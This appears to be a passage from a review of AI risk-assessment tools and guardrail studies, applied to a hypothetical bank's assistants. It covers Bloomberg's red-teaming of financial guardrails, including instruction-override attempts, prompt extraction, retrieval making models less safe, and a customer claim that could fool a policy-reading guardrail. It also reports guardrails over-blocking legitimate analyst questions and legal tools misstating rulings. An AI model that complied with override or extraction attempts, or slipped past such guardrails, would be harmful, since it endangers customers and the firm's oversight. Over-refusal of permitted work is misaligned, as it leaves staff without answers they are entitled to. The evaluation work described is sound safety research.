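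The rewritten use case also omits that Zillow was spending its own money based on the forecasts, which made the error so expensive. It mentions only users who want information. Tirupathi and colleagues advise people to describe the AI's tasks in detail. The bank should also describe how customers might act on each answer, for instance by scheduling a mortgage payment.

### Whether relevance is a matter of fact

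Fact-checking methods work on statements that records can confirm or refute, such as "Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund rule". Tirupathi and colleagues argue that "false information is a risk for this chatbot" is a different kind of statement. Equally informed experts can disagree about it because the answer depends partly on evidence and partly on which harms they choose to consider. LITMUS therefore deals only with the evidence and leaves the judgement to people.

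For example, two managers at the bank might disagree about whether to list environmental harm as a risk even though they agree on how much electricity the public assistant uses, so more data about electricity would not settle the matter. One lists it because the bank has promised to reduce its emissions, and the other leaves it out because no customer will notice.

A bank could try to make relevance a question of fact by setting a standard in advance. It might call a risk relevant if at least one conversation in a million is likely to cost a customer £100 or more. The managers would then disagree only about the estimate, which evidence can improve. Somebody still has to choose the £100 and decide whether harm to people other than customers counts, so the argument is right that values matter. But the bank can make most of these choices once, in writing, before it looks at individual risks,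 which would also make it harder to dismiss an inconvenient risk later.

The experts agreed least about whether a passage supported a statement, which is mainly a question of careful reading. Their disagreement may simply reflect short passages and vague labels, so it does not prove the argument.

If the argument is right, it also limits what can be concluded from the F1 scores. Calculating them required treating each of the 320 pairs as having one correct answer, so some of the "errors", like the one in the credit example, may be reasonable judgements that differ from the label.

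### When there is no evidence

*FactReasoner* distinguishes three results for an atom: the evidence supports it, contradicts it, or leaves it undecided, with a probability near 0.5. LITMUS counts only support in favour of a risk, and its final verdict labels both other results "contradicting". A risk that nobody has studied therefore gets the same verdict as one that researchers have studied and ruled out.

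If some customers start using their own AI agents to deal with the bank, two AI systems will exchange messages that no person reads. This could go wrong in new ways that few articles would discuss. When Tirupathi and colleagues ran LITMUS on a separate set of 269 use cases, multi-agent risks often came out as unsupported, which they attribute to how little has been published about them. They advise users to treat undecided results as gaps in the evidence and to ask experts about new dangers. A simpler safeguard would be to show "no evidence found" as a third verdict, since the method already calculates it.

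A large literature on a risk can cause the opposite error. In another published example, a system analyses data to manage a fleet of vehicles and make driving safer. LITMUS reports exposure to toxic content as a relevant risk, with a probability of 0.98, because AI training data from public websites often contains toxic text. Nothing in the description indicates that the system learned from such text or writes anything for the public. Both errors occur because the verdict depends partly on how much people have written about a risk.

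### Severity, affected people and mitigations

LITMUS produces a *risk card*, a short record of the use case, the risk and the evidence. The card does not estimate how likely or severe the harm is. For the car's voice commands, LITMUS reports both unfair discrimination and competition between developers as relevant, though it finds far fewer supporting passages for the second. Tirupathi and colleagues suggest using such differences to grade relevance as high, medium or low. Such grades, like the percentages in the MIT repository, would mostly measure how much attention a subject gets. IBM's *Risk Categorization* describes a separate function in Risk Atlas Nexus that rates severity using the legal levels of the EU's AI Act. Those levels are too broad for comparing a wrong due date with a wrong branch address.

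LITMUS also doesn't distinguish between the groups of people a risk affects. It gives "false information" one verdict, whether it harms a customer who pays late, the call-centre staff who deal with the complaint, or the bank. It suggests no mitigations, so the bank would have to find them in another tool or catalogue.

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) try to fill some of these gaps by matching a new product with past incidents. Their software compares the product's description and eight features, such as the technology, the field and the intended users, with those of 2,034 incidents. It shows the five best matches, with ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and a language model suggests mitigations. For a digital wallet, the software found a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. The bank's assistant could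 fail in the same way, although the two companies are in different fields.

In a test with 50 products, GPT-4o chose RiskLens's match over one based only on similar wording in 212 of 246 comparisons. But GPT-4o had also rated the 50,000 pairs used to train the software, so the test partly measures whether the software had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's judgements. The researchers agreed with 86 per cent of the 50 judgements they compared with their own, which gives some reassurance about the ranking of incidents.

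When 21 people with experience of AI tried RiskLens, they pointed out considerations that the eight features did not cover, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and applicable law. Each of these can change the bank's decision. For example, the bank's fixed answers about payment dates are an existing safeguard, and its customers in arrears are a vulnerable group. Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response. They also asked the participants how useful the suggested mitigations were, but did not test whether any would prevent harm.

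## Experiments with general safeguards in specialised deployments

Software can suggest a guardrail for the bank's assistant, but the bank has to test the guardrail to find out how much it would catch there. In 2025, Gehrmann and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg ran this kind of test on four general-purpose guardrails, using thousands of questions that people had put to financial software. With default settings, the best guardrail caught only 22 per cent of the unsafe questions.

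### The duties behind the finance taxonomy

The team first had to decide what "unsafe" means in finance. They started from the legal duties of three kinds of company. *Buy-side* firms, such as pension funds and wealth managers, invest money or advise others on investing it. *Sell-side* firms, such as brokers and investment banks, arrange trades. Technology vendors supply both with software.

Some of these duties concern information. Anti-money-laundering laws require firms to collect passports and other personal documents, and privacy laws restrict who may see them. Many firms also hold information that would move a share price if made public. A chatbot with access to all these records could give more useful answers, but it could also break the law by disclosing what the records contain.

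Other duties concern communication. An investment adviser's marketing must not mislead clients or omit facts that change its meaning, and a recommendation has to suit the client who receives it. A supervisor may have to approve a message to a large group of clients, and the firm may have to file it with a regulator. Firms also must not manipulate prices or trade on confidential information, and sell-side firms must watch their clients' trades for signs of abuse.

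The taxonomy has 14 categories. Several, such as offensive language and discrimination, also appear in general risk catalogues. The table shows some of the categories that depend more on the setting.

| Category | What it covers | Example of an unsafe question |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential disclosure | Sensitive business or personal information that is not public | Which unannounced products will a company release next year? |
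| Financial services impartiality | Recommending trades, prices, brokers or investors | Should I buy a certain fund today? |
| Financial services misconduct | Insider information, price manipulation, bribery, or telling one client what another is doing | What has a rival firm been asking about today? |
| Irrelevance | Anything unrelated to the firm's business | Should I quit my job? |
| Social media headline risk | Violence, weapons, drugs and other subjects that could embarrass the firm | Who would win a cage match between two named people? |

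The same answer can be riskier for one firm than for another. Wealth managers routinely give investment advice, but a software vendor whose chatbot recommends a fund may accidentally become a provider of financial advice. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore expect each firm to adapt the definitions to its product and jurisdiction. They did not study consumer finance, so the bank would have to add its own categories, such as harmful advice to customers in arrears.

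### Two sets of test questions

Bloomberg held four red-teaming exercises with people from security, AI engineering and finance, who questioned systems that look up news and company filings before answering. The exercises produced 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs. Annotators labelled each one by majority vote and judged 5,898 inputs and 772 outputs unsafe.

The team also needed harmless questions, because a guardrail that flagged everything would catch every unsafe input. Subject experts wrote 649 queries of the kind a customer would ask in the normal course of business. A guardrail's *false-positive rate* is the share of these queries that it flags.

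The four guardrails were Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google, and AEGIS, an adaptation of Llama Guard with more categories. Each is a language model that takes a message and a list of forbidden categories and classifies the message as safe or unsafe. The team ran each guardrail with its default list and then with a list that included definitions from the finance taxonomy.

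| Guardrail | List of categories | Recall on inputs | Precision on inputs | Recall on outputs | Ordinary queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Default | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Default | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.2% |
| AEGIS | Default | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma | Default | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard | Finance | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
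| Llama Guard 3 | Finance | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | Finance | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Finance | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 32.8% |

With default settings, Llama Guard 3 caught about 1,300 of the 5,898 unsafe inputs and missed about 4,600. Its precision was 0.91, partly because more than half of the red-teaming inputs were unsafe. Flagging every input would have given a precision of 0.57. Real customers ask far fewer unsafe questions, so precision would be much lower in deployment.

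The guardrails did worse on outputs, which tend to be long and nuanced. The systems' own safeguards had also blocked some answers before anyone could collect them, so the easiest cases may be missing from the 7,340.

### Why the finance prompt did not solve the problem

Adding the finance definitions raised ShieldGemma's recall from 0.10 to 0.35. But it also made ShieldGemma flag about 213 of the 649 ordinary queries, which would be too many for a filter in a product with paying customers. Adding the definitions to Llama Guard lowered its recall from 0.07 to 0.02.

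Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that the models had learned their original categories too firmly for a new prompt to change them. IBM's guardrail, which was not in the test, is an example of how this can happen. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that people labelled 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses to help train it. The labels covered bias, violence, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour and attempts to manipulate the model. A model can learn to recognise insults from these labels, but not to judge whether a fund recommendation suits the client.

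ShieldGemma's false alarms may have another cause. It gives a yes-or-no answer for one category at a time, and the finance list covered eight of the taxonomy's categories. If each of the eight checks wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless queries, independently of the others, together they would flag about 34 per cent.

The guardrails performed poorly even allowing for inputs they were arguably not meant to detect. The unsafe inputs included 1,687 attempts to override a system's instructions, and Meta offers a separate tool for those, which the team did not test. Leaving out these attempts would raise Llama Guard 3's default recall only from 0.22 to about 0.24.

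The guardrails also performed poorly on subjects they were built to cover. Most of their original categories, including violence, weapons and self-harm, fall under social media headline risk. Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and AEGIS had F1 scores of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.76 on their makers' own tests, but 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58 on Bloomberg's headline risk. All eight combinations of guardrail and list failed to flag a simple question about whether the Indian government is corrupt.

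Part of this drop comes from differences in definition. A question about a cage match might embarrass Bloomberg, but few people would call it dangerous. For the Bloomberg scores, a guardrail also had to name the right category. Even when any flag counted as a success, no guardrail caught more than 46 per cent of headline risk with default settings. The guardrails did better on messages close to their original categories, such as questions about crime or racial discrimination. The bank therefore can't learn much from a vendor's F1 score until it knows which messages the vendor used and what the vendor counted as unsafe.

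### False alarms when attacks are rare

The number of false alarms per malicious query depends on how rare malicious queries are, as well as on the guardrail. In an example from Gehrmann and colleagues, one query in 10,000 is malicious. Even a guardrail that catches every malicious query, but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, would then produce about 100 false alarms for each malicious query.

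The general formula is:

Precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here *b* is the *base rate* (the share of queries that are malicious), *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table applies the example's base rate to a million queries, assuming the measured guardrails would have the same recall on real attacks as in the red-teaming.

| Guardrail | Malicious queries caught, of 100 | Harmless queries flagged, of 999,900 | False flags per catch |
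|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall, 1% false positives | 100 | 9,999 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 3, default | 22 | About 2,000 | About 90 |
| AEGIS, default | 17 | About 5,000 | About 300 |
| ShieldGemma, finance list | 35 | About 328,000 | About 9,400 |

Llama Guard 3 looks best, but its false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent comes from a single flagged query out of 649. Even the two guardrails that flagged none could have a true rate of nearly 0.5 per cent, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of tests. At this base rate, a guardrail with perfect recall could wrongly flag at most one harmless query in 10,000 if half of its flags are to be correct. The bank would need about 30,000 harmless test queries without a false flag to be confident of that rate.

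A guardrail is much more precise when the problem it detects is common. Suppose 5 per cent of the questions to an investment chatbot ask for advice that the firm may not give. In a million questions, a guardrail with perfect recall and the same 1 per cent false-positive rate would catch all 50,000 of these and wrongly flag 9,500 others, for a precision of 84 per cent. A bank could reasonably use this guardrail to catch requests for advice but not to detect rare attacks.

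The effect of a false alarm depends on what the bank does with flagged queries. Blocking the query leaves a customer without an answer, while sending it to a reviewer takes staff time. At one minute each, 9,999 false flags would take about 167 hours to review. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend that firms review flagged messages, use them to improve the guardrail, and suspend users who repeatedly try to break the system. Suspensions could make a guardrail with low recall more useful, since somebody who tries 20 times is likely to trigger it at least once.

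### Disclaimers and blocked topics

General chatbots can handle sensitive subjects with two safeguards that are easier to implement, a disclaimer or a refusal to discuss the subject. Both make some sense when the developer knows nothing about the person asking. A notice to consult a professional may lead some users to do so, and most people lose very little when a chatbot refuses to discuss somebody's alleged crimes.

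A financial analyst *is* the professional, and may need to ask about these subjects. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a system that gives analysts a first overview of a company. It may have to answer whether the company has used child labour or been sued by investors. A general guardrail could block both questions, although experts in the field would consider them appropriate. The block would cause harm if the analyst then recommended the company without knowing about a lawsuit.

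Disclaimers can also fail to meet a regulated firm's obligations. If a broker's chatbot leaves out a fund's risks, adding "this is not financial advice" neither discloses them nor provides a supervisor's approval where the rules require it. Disclaimers can still be useful, and for the company overviews, Gehrmann and colleagues suggest showing them with answers on sensitive topics and blocking only questions that seek confidential information. Blocking questions about other companies' lawsuits would limit the bank's public assistant very little, but it would make a research tool for the bank's investment staff much less useful.

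### Limits of the Bloomberg study

The questions come from one firm's systems, and the people who wrote them had been trained on the taxonomy. These writers concentrated on some categories and avoided others. For example, only ten unsafe inputs concern discrimination, so the result for that category is almost meaningless. Customers who run into a risk by accident may also phrase their questions differently from these writers.

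The guardrails in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The study therefore supports the claim that a guardrail can lose most of its value in a new setting more strongly than it supports any claim about products on sale today.

The taxonomy also covers only risks that are visible in the text. If many investors rely on one model that favours certain shares, they could destabilise the market even though each answer looks harmless. A single answer can also seem innocent without its question, such as saying that a company "is great at that" when the user asked which accountant to use to avoid an audit. The study measured detection, so it does not show how much harm a flag would have prevented, which is the *e* in the residual-risk formula.

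### Retrieval in legal research tools

Guardrails check for bad answers after a model has written them, while retrieval is meant to prevent them. Law is an obvious place to use retrieval, and legal publishers made strong promises about it. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters said that retrieval cut hallucinations in one product to nearly zero.

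In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these promises with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They classed refusals, answers that missed the question and answers without proper citations as incomplete, and the last column in the table leaves these out.

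| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, when the tool gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI overall, but mainly because it so often failed to give a full answer. A bank that counted only false answers might buy a tool that helps few of its customers. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more room for errors and give lawyers more to check.

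All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. This suggests that retrieval helps, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the publishers' products differ from GPT-4 in other ways.

Many of the errors would be hard for a user to notice. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided, with a link to the real case. In a preliminary test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Magesh and colleagues explain that search software usually looks for similar wording, but whether a legal text applies depends on the place, the date and any special conditions. The bank's assistant could make similar errors if it retrieved last year's fees or the terms of a mortgage that the customer does not have.

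Some guardrails, including the IBM guardrail that Padhi and colleagues describe, check whether an answer agrees with the retrieved text. This check might catch an answer that states the opposite of what a court decided. But it would pass an accurate summary of an overruled case, because the summary matches the document. For the bank, deleting old fee schedules from the collection may help more than checking answers against them.

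The error rates come from tests in spring 2024 and are out of date. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI published a comparison of three legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 American legal research questions, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI tools were more accurate than lawyers. But Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and another publisher, vLex, withdrew before the results came out. Law firms that use these publishers' products cannot learn from this benchmark whether their tools have improved.

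### How retrieval changes a model's safety

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared how eleven models responded to dangerous requests with and without retrieval. They found that retrieval could make a model less safe, even if the model was safe by itself and the documents were harmless.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) looked for the cause by changing only the documents. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated documents. All the documents came from Wikipedia.

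Every model gave unsafe responses most often when its prompt contained the answer. The share of harmful questions answered correctly rose from 16 to 83 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 10 to 41 per cent for Phi-4. Documents on the same topic made Qwen clearly less safe, but three of the other models gave unsafe responses about as often as before or less often. Unrelated documents made all five models safer, so longer prompts alone do not explain the increases.

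Without documents, Qwen was the third safest of the five, but when the documents contained the answer it was the least safe. A developer who tested the models without retrieval could therefore have chosen badly. How much this matters depends on what the assistant can look up. The bank's public assistant would search pages about mortgages and fees, which contain few dangerous instructions. Its coding assistant might search reports about security flaws, so the bank has more reason to repeat the safety tests for that one.

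In the same experiment, the benefit of retrieval depended on finding the right document. On a separate set of harmless questions, the models answered 4 to 10 per cent correctly from memory and 82 to 92 per cent with the right document. When the researchers mixed in distracting documents, accuracy fell to between 20 and 33 per cent.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out "specialised advice", such as medical and legal advice, because the category is often poorly defined and depends heavily on context. The omission is understandable in a general benchmark, but bad advice is one of the bank's main concerns. The researchers also used three automatic judges, including Llama Guard 3 and a smaller version of ShieldGemma, to decide which responses were unsafe. These judges are probably more reliable on violence and crime, the subjects of this test, than they were on Bloomberg's financial questions.

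### Classifiers that read the deployer's policy

Newer guardrails do not need a fixed list of categories, which is the most direct reply to the Bloomberg study. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes in October 2025. The deployer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reads it with each message, reasons about whether the message breaks it and gives a verdict. To change the rules, the deployer edits the text. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes ready-made policies that OpenAI has published for protecting teenagers.

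The bank could write a rule that its assistant must not promise refunds unless staff have already approved them. A general guardrail has no category for this, and the simple filter for offers and waivers that the bank considered earlier would also block the approved refunds.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model classified 46.3 per cent of messages correctly under several policies at once, compared with 32.5 per cent for the general model it was based on. A message counted as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every policy, which is a hard standard. If there were six policies and a model was right on each 88 per cent of the time, independently, it would be right on all six for only 46 per cent of messages.

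OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than the policy-reading model, especially on complex risks, and that reasoning about every message takes time and computing power. It therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which messages need a closer look, so the policy-reading model never checks a risky message that those classifiers miss.

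### What the 2026 tests found

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of guardrail on 1,000 invented conversations in ten areas, including fraud, privacy and specialised advice. Each conversation had three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest contained about 16 separate rules. The next had about 29 and included exceptions and conditions, like the bank's rule on refunds. The hardest expressed its rules through a fictional framework, so a model could not rely on what it already knew. The guardrail had to list every rule the conversation broke, and the table shows how often the list was exactly right.

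| Model | How it read the policy | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | All at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The results for exceptions and conditions are the most useful to the bank, because real policies contain many of them. When gpt-oss-safeguard read the whole policy, it almost never produced the right list. When it checked one rule at a time, with the related rules supplied, it succeeded 42.3 per cent of the time. A bank that pastes its whole compliance manual into the guardrail should therefore expect poor results. It would do better to split the manual into single rules and attach the exceptions to each.

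Somebody who understands the rules has to do that work, and it makes the guardrail more expensive to run. Checking 50,000 conversations a month against 29 rules would take 1.45 million checks, so the bank would probably begin with the few rules that protect customers most.

Some models also reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it, and treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own. Others applied an exception that did not fit because a phrase resembled it. With the bank's refund rule, a customer who wrote "your colleague already approved this" might cause the guardrail to let an unauthorised promise through. The guardrail could check the customer's claim only if it had access to the bank's records.

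Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do at the same task, so the scores don't show whether a trained compliance officer would do better. The test conversations each break between five and seven rules on average. Most of the bank's chats should break none, and the test does not measure how often a guardrail would flag those by mistake.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a newer design for handling long policies, in which a model moves through a tree of policies, selects the one that applies and then classifies the message. On its developers' 7,033 test cases, the model judged safety correctly 93.72 per cent of the time, and the whole process took about a quarter of a second. This accuracy is not comparable with the scores on SafePyramid, because deciding whether a message is safe is easier than listing every broken rule. An accuracy of 94 per cent could still mean many false alarms.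 If the model wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless messages, and one message in 10,000 was malicious, the bank would get about 300 false flags for each real attack.

Neither OpenAI nor Zhang and colleagues used Bloomberg's questions, so it is unclear how much of the gap in finance the newer classifiers would close. The bank could find out for its own assistant by running one of them for a few weeks without letting it block anything. Staff would check the flagged conversations to estimate precision, and a random sample of the others to look for what the classifier had missed.

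## User studies of risk assessment tools

Before the bank can test a guardrail, its staff have to decide which harms the guardrail should prevent. Several research groups have built tools to help with this decision, from structured documents to software that suggests risks as a person types. They have given the tools to developers, designers and other professionals, and measured what these people wrote when using the tools or what they thought of them. It is much harder to find out whether the resulting products do less harm.

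### Risk Cards

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early design that needs no special software, in which a short public document, or card, describes each risk. The card names the risk, places it in existing taxonomies such as DeepMind's, and cites evidence or a realistic scenario of harm. It also lists who could suffer which kind of harm, gives a sample prompt with a harmful reply, and states what else has to happen before anyone is hurt.

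The conditions for harm are probably the most useful part of the card for a deployer. For example, one card covers *prompt extraction*, in which a model reveals the hidden instructions its developer gave it. This does damage only if an outsider obtains the instructions, recognises them as genuine and acts on them. An outsider can do little with the instructions for the bank's public assistant if they cover only tone and opening hours, but the same card describes a serious risk for the coding assistant if an engineer has put a password in its instructions.

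To select cards, the deployer writes down what the application does, then narrows the set by language and taxonomy category. Derczynski and colleagues suggest asking who will use the system, what they expect from it, what data they will enter, how public the outputs will be, what people will use them for, and who is liable if something goes wrong. The deployer of a novelist's writing aid could omit the card on false claims, but the bank's public assistant needs it because customers will schedule payments based on its answers.

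For each selected card, assessors then try to produce the harm by hand, recording the prompts that failed as well as those that worked. The team prefers people to automatic classifiers because classifiers miss some harms, work badly in many languages and go out of date. The assessors should know the subject, and if the risk is a stereotype, they should include members of the stereotyped group.

The cards have no field for mitigations and no method for ranking risks. The paper offers a starter set of cards but no trial with users, so it does not show whether a team would find more of the risks in its own deployment with the cards than without them.

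### Farsight and the number of harms people name

*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a tool called Farsight. The team had first interviewed ten people at Google who wrote prompts for AI applications. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing, so the team put Farsight inside the program where people write and test prompts.

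Farsight compares a prompt with reports from the AI Incident Database and displays the closest ones. A language model also suggests ways people might use or misuse the application, who could be affected, and how. The user can edit and extend these suggestions in a branching diagram. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the diagram.

The team compared both versions against a guide in a Google Doc, which combined Microsoft's harm-modelling exercise with an academic list of 20 kinds of harm. The participants were 42 Google employees, including software engineers, product managers and linguists. Each listed possible harms for three or four products.

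| Product | Help available | Time limit | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email summariser | None | 10 minutes | 42 |
| Toxicity classifier | Farsight, Farsight Lite or the guide | 25 minutes | 42 |
| Article summariser | None | 10 minutes | 42 |
| Maths tutor | A different tool from before | 25 minutes | 28 |

The study had six conditions with seven people in each, which differed in the tools people used and the order they used them in. Comparing the harms people named for the two summarisers shows whether they got better at thinking of harms by themselves. On average, they named 2.42 more harms after using Farsight than before, 3.00 more after Farsight Lite, and 0.14 fewer after the written guide.

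People also listed about four more harms while using either version of Farsight than while using the guide. This is weaker evidence that they were thinking better, because they could select harms that the software had written for them. They had no such help with the article summariser, but they started that task straight after using the tool, so the gain might not last until their next project.

Farsight also changed how people looked for harms. Before using it, most started with ways the product could fail, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started with a particular user and situation. For the toxicity classifier, Farsight sometimes suggested that an HR department might use the classifier to screen job applicants. Participants then considered the applicants it would wrongly reject, and then the damage to the employer's efforts to hire a more diverse staff. At the bank, an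 engineer with the same habit would go from "the model may invent a fee waiver" to considering the customer who spends the money and then owes the fee.

It is less clear whether the extra harms were worth knowing about. Seven raters, including four who co-wrote the paper, graded 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced them. Neither grade differed significantly between the tools, but the ratings are too inconsistent to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the harms stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters graded the likelihood of this as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. The study could therefore have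 missed a noticeable change in how serious the average harm was.

Farsight suggested no mitigations, and some participants disliked this. One felt anxious after reading about misuses they could not stop. Another feared that warnings without mitigations would use up people's "empathy quota" and displace more useful work. Others thought of mitigations unprompted, such as letting people appeal when a classifier removed their posts. The team later added links to safety resources.

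The result for the written guide is a reason not to assume that staff will think of more harms after reading longer guides for practitioners, such as the *Generative AI Ethics Playbook* and the *LLM Ethics Whitepaper*. But the study did not test either document, and some participants valued the list of harms in the Google Doc as a "mental checklist". A guide may work better as a reference for people who have time to study it than as a 25-minute exercise.

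### How RiskRAG drafts a report

The bank licenses a model that somebody else built, so it also needs to know that model's weaknesses. Developers are supposed to describe them in a *model card*, a document published alongside the model. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 461,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 of the cards, or 14 per cent, had a section related to risk, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact copies of another card's. Removing the copies left 2,672 cards.

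RiskRAG uses these cards and 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database to draft a fuller risk report. The "RAG" in its name stands for retrieval-augmented generation. It works in five steps:

1. *Find similar models.* The software compares a description of the model with the other cards and with the incident reports, and retrieves the closest matches.
2. *Rewrite the risks.* GPT-4o turns the retrieved text into short statements that begin with a verb, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions". It sorts them into categories and tries to adapt them to the model in question.
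3. *Connect them to uses.* Another tool generates realistic uses for the model and keeps the four most likely. The software links each risk to the uses in which it could arise.
4. *Add mitigations.* The software takes these from the similar models' cards and links them to risks. For inappropriate suggestions, it proposes filtering the outputs.
5. *Rank the risks.* A risk ranks higher if it applies to more of the example uses, or if it comes from an incident in which somebody was harmed.

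Other developers recommended the mitigations. As with the links in LILAC, a match means that somebody considered the mitigation suitable, which is not evidence that it worked.

The ranking assumes that a risk affecting more uses will have a greater impact. This makes some sense for a developer whose customers will use the model in many ways, but much less for a deployer with one use. Suppose the four example uses for the bank's model are answering customers, writing code, summarising reports and drafting letters. "States false information" applies to all four, and "writes insecure code" applies to one. The count alone puts false information first, even when the bank is reading the report to prepare its coding assistant. The count also ignores severity, so a minor risk in four uses outranks a severe risk in one unless the incident records correct the order.

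Rao and colleagues call the rule a simple initial method and warn that a biased incident database would distort it. The bank could avoid the main problem by replacing the example uses with its own use and having staff judge the probability and severity of each risk in that use.

### How many relevant risks RiskRAG retrieves

To test the retrieval, the team took 215 popular model cards that described risks, gave RiskRAG only the descriptions of the models, and compared its list with the risks the developers had written. A program used similarity of meaning to judge whether two statements matched.

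| Similar cards retrieved | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

The team chose ten cards for its later studies. At that setting, if a developer had listed eight risks, RiskRAG would produce a list of about 30 that included six of them. The other 24 or so would not match anything on the developer's card.

Many of those 24 may be real risks. The team read the results for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of the extra risks relevant. For example, the card for one of Google's text models mentioned biased training data and harmful content, and RiskRAG added false statements and poor performance in unsupported languages. Other extras repeated a risk in different words or belonged to a different model's use. The test measured precision before RiskRAG's later steps, which should remove some of these. The true precision is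 therefore probably higher than 0.20, but nobody has measured it on a large sample.

The recall figure may be too high. Developers often adapt one another's cards, and the team removed only exact copies, so a lightly edited version of the hidden text could remain for RiskRAG to find. Because the test checks only for risks that developers commonly write down, it also cannot show whether RiskRAG would find the risks they overlook, which are the ones a deployer most needs help with. These figures do not cover the mitigations or the ranking.

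Some errors also remain after adaptation to the model. RiskRAG listed a risk that one model might spread disinformation by creating false images, although that model could only read and describe images. The team expects developers to correct the drafts, and somebody who knows the model would spot this mistake at once, but a bank employee who has only the report might miss it.

### RiskRAG's two user studies

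In a preliminary study, 50 AI developers compared a RiskRAG report with the risk sections of an ordinary model card. They imagined using a model to screen job applicants and wrote an email asking their manager to approve it. They rated both from 1 to 5, and 74 per cent preferred the RiskRAG report.

RiskRAG outscored the model card most on the range of risks (4.46 to 3.40) and on clear strategies for reducing them (4.08 to 3.08). Their scores for relevance to the use case, 4.27 and 4.04, did not differ significantly. Relevance is the quality a deployer needs most, and it was one of the team's design requirements. Rao and colleagues suggest adding a tool such as Farsight, which starts from a particular application. All 50 participants were men living in the United States, so the study may have missed concerns about hiring that other people would raise.

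A larger study recruited 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals, to include people who read such reports as well as those who write them. Each person chose between two models for describing photographs on a news organisation's web pages, and between two others for subtitling broadcasts. They first chose using short descriptions of the models and explained their choices. They then read about a past incident and a risk report, and could change their choices. The report was RiskRAG's for one pair of models and the original cards for the other.

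Three of the paper's authors scored the final explanations by counting the risks and mitigations and grading the argument. After reading RiskRAG's reports, developers and designers named more risks and argued better, and developers also named more mitigations. The media professionals' explanations also scored higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The paper also concludes that RiskRAG made people more cautious, and some participants did write that they would now test a model for bias or train their staff first. The quantitative evidence is weaker. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice after reading either kind of report. Their confidence fell further with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among developers, 82 per cent changed their choice of model after reading a RiskRAG report and 76 per cent after reading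 an ordinary card. The incident that everyone read about may have caused much of this reconsideration.

The RiskRAG user study used pairs of models chosen to have comparable strengths and risks, so that neither model was the right choice. This design let the team examine how people reasoned, but it could not show whether RiskRAG leads anyone to choose a safer model.

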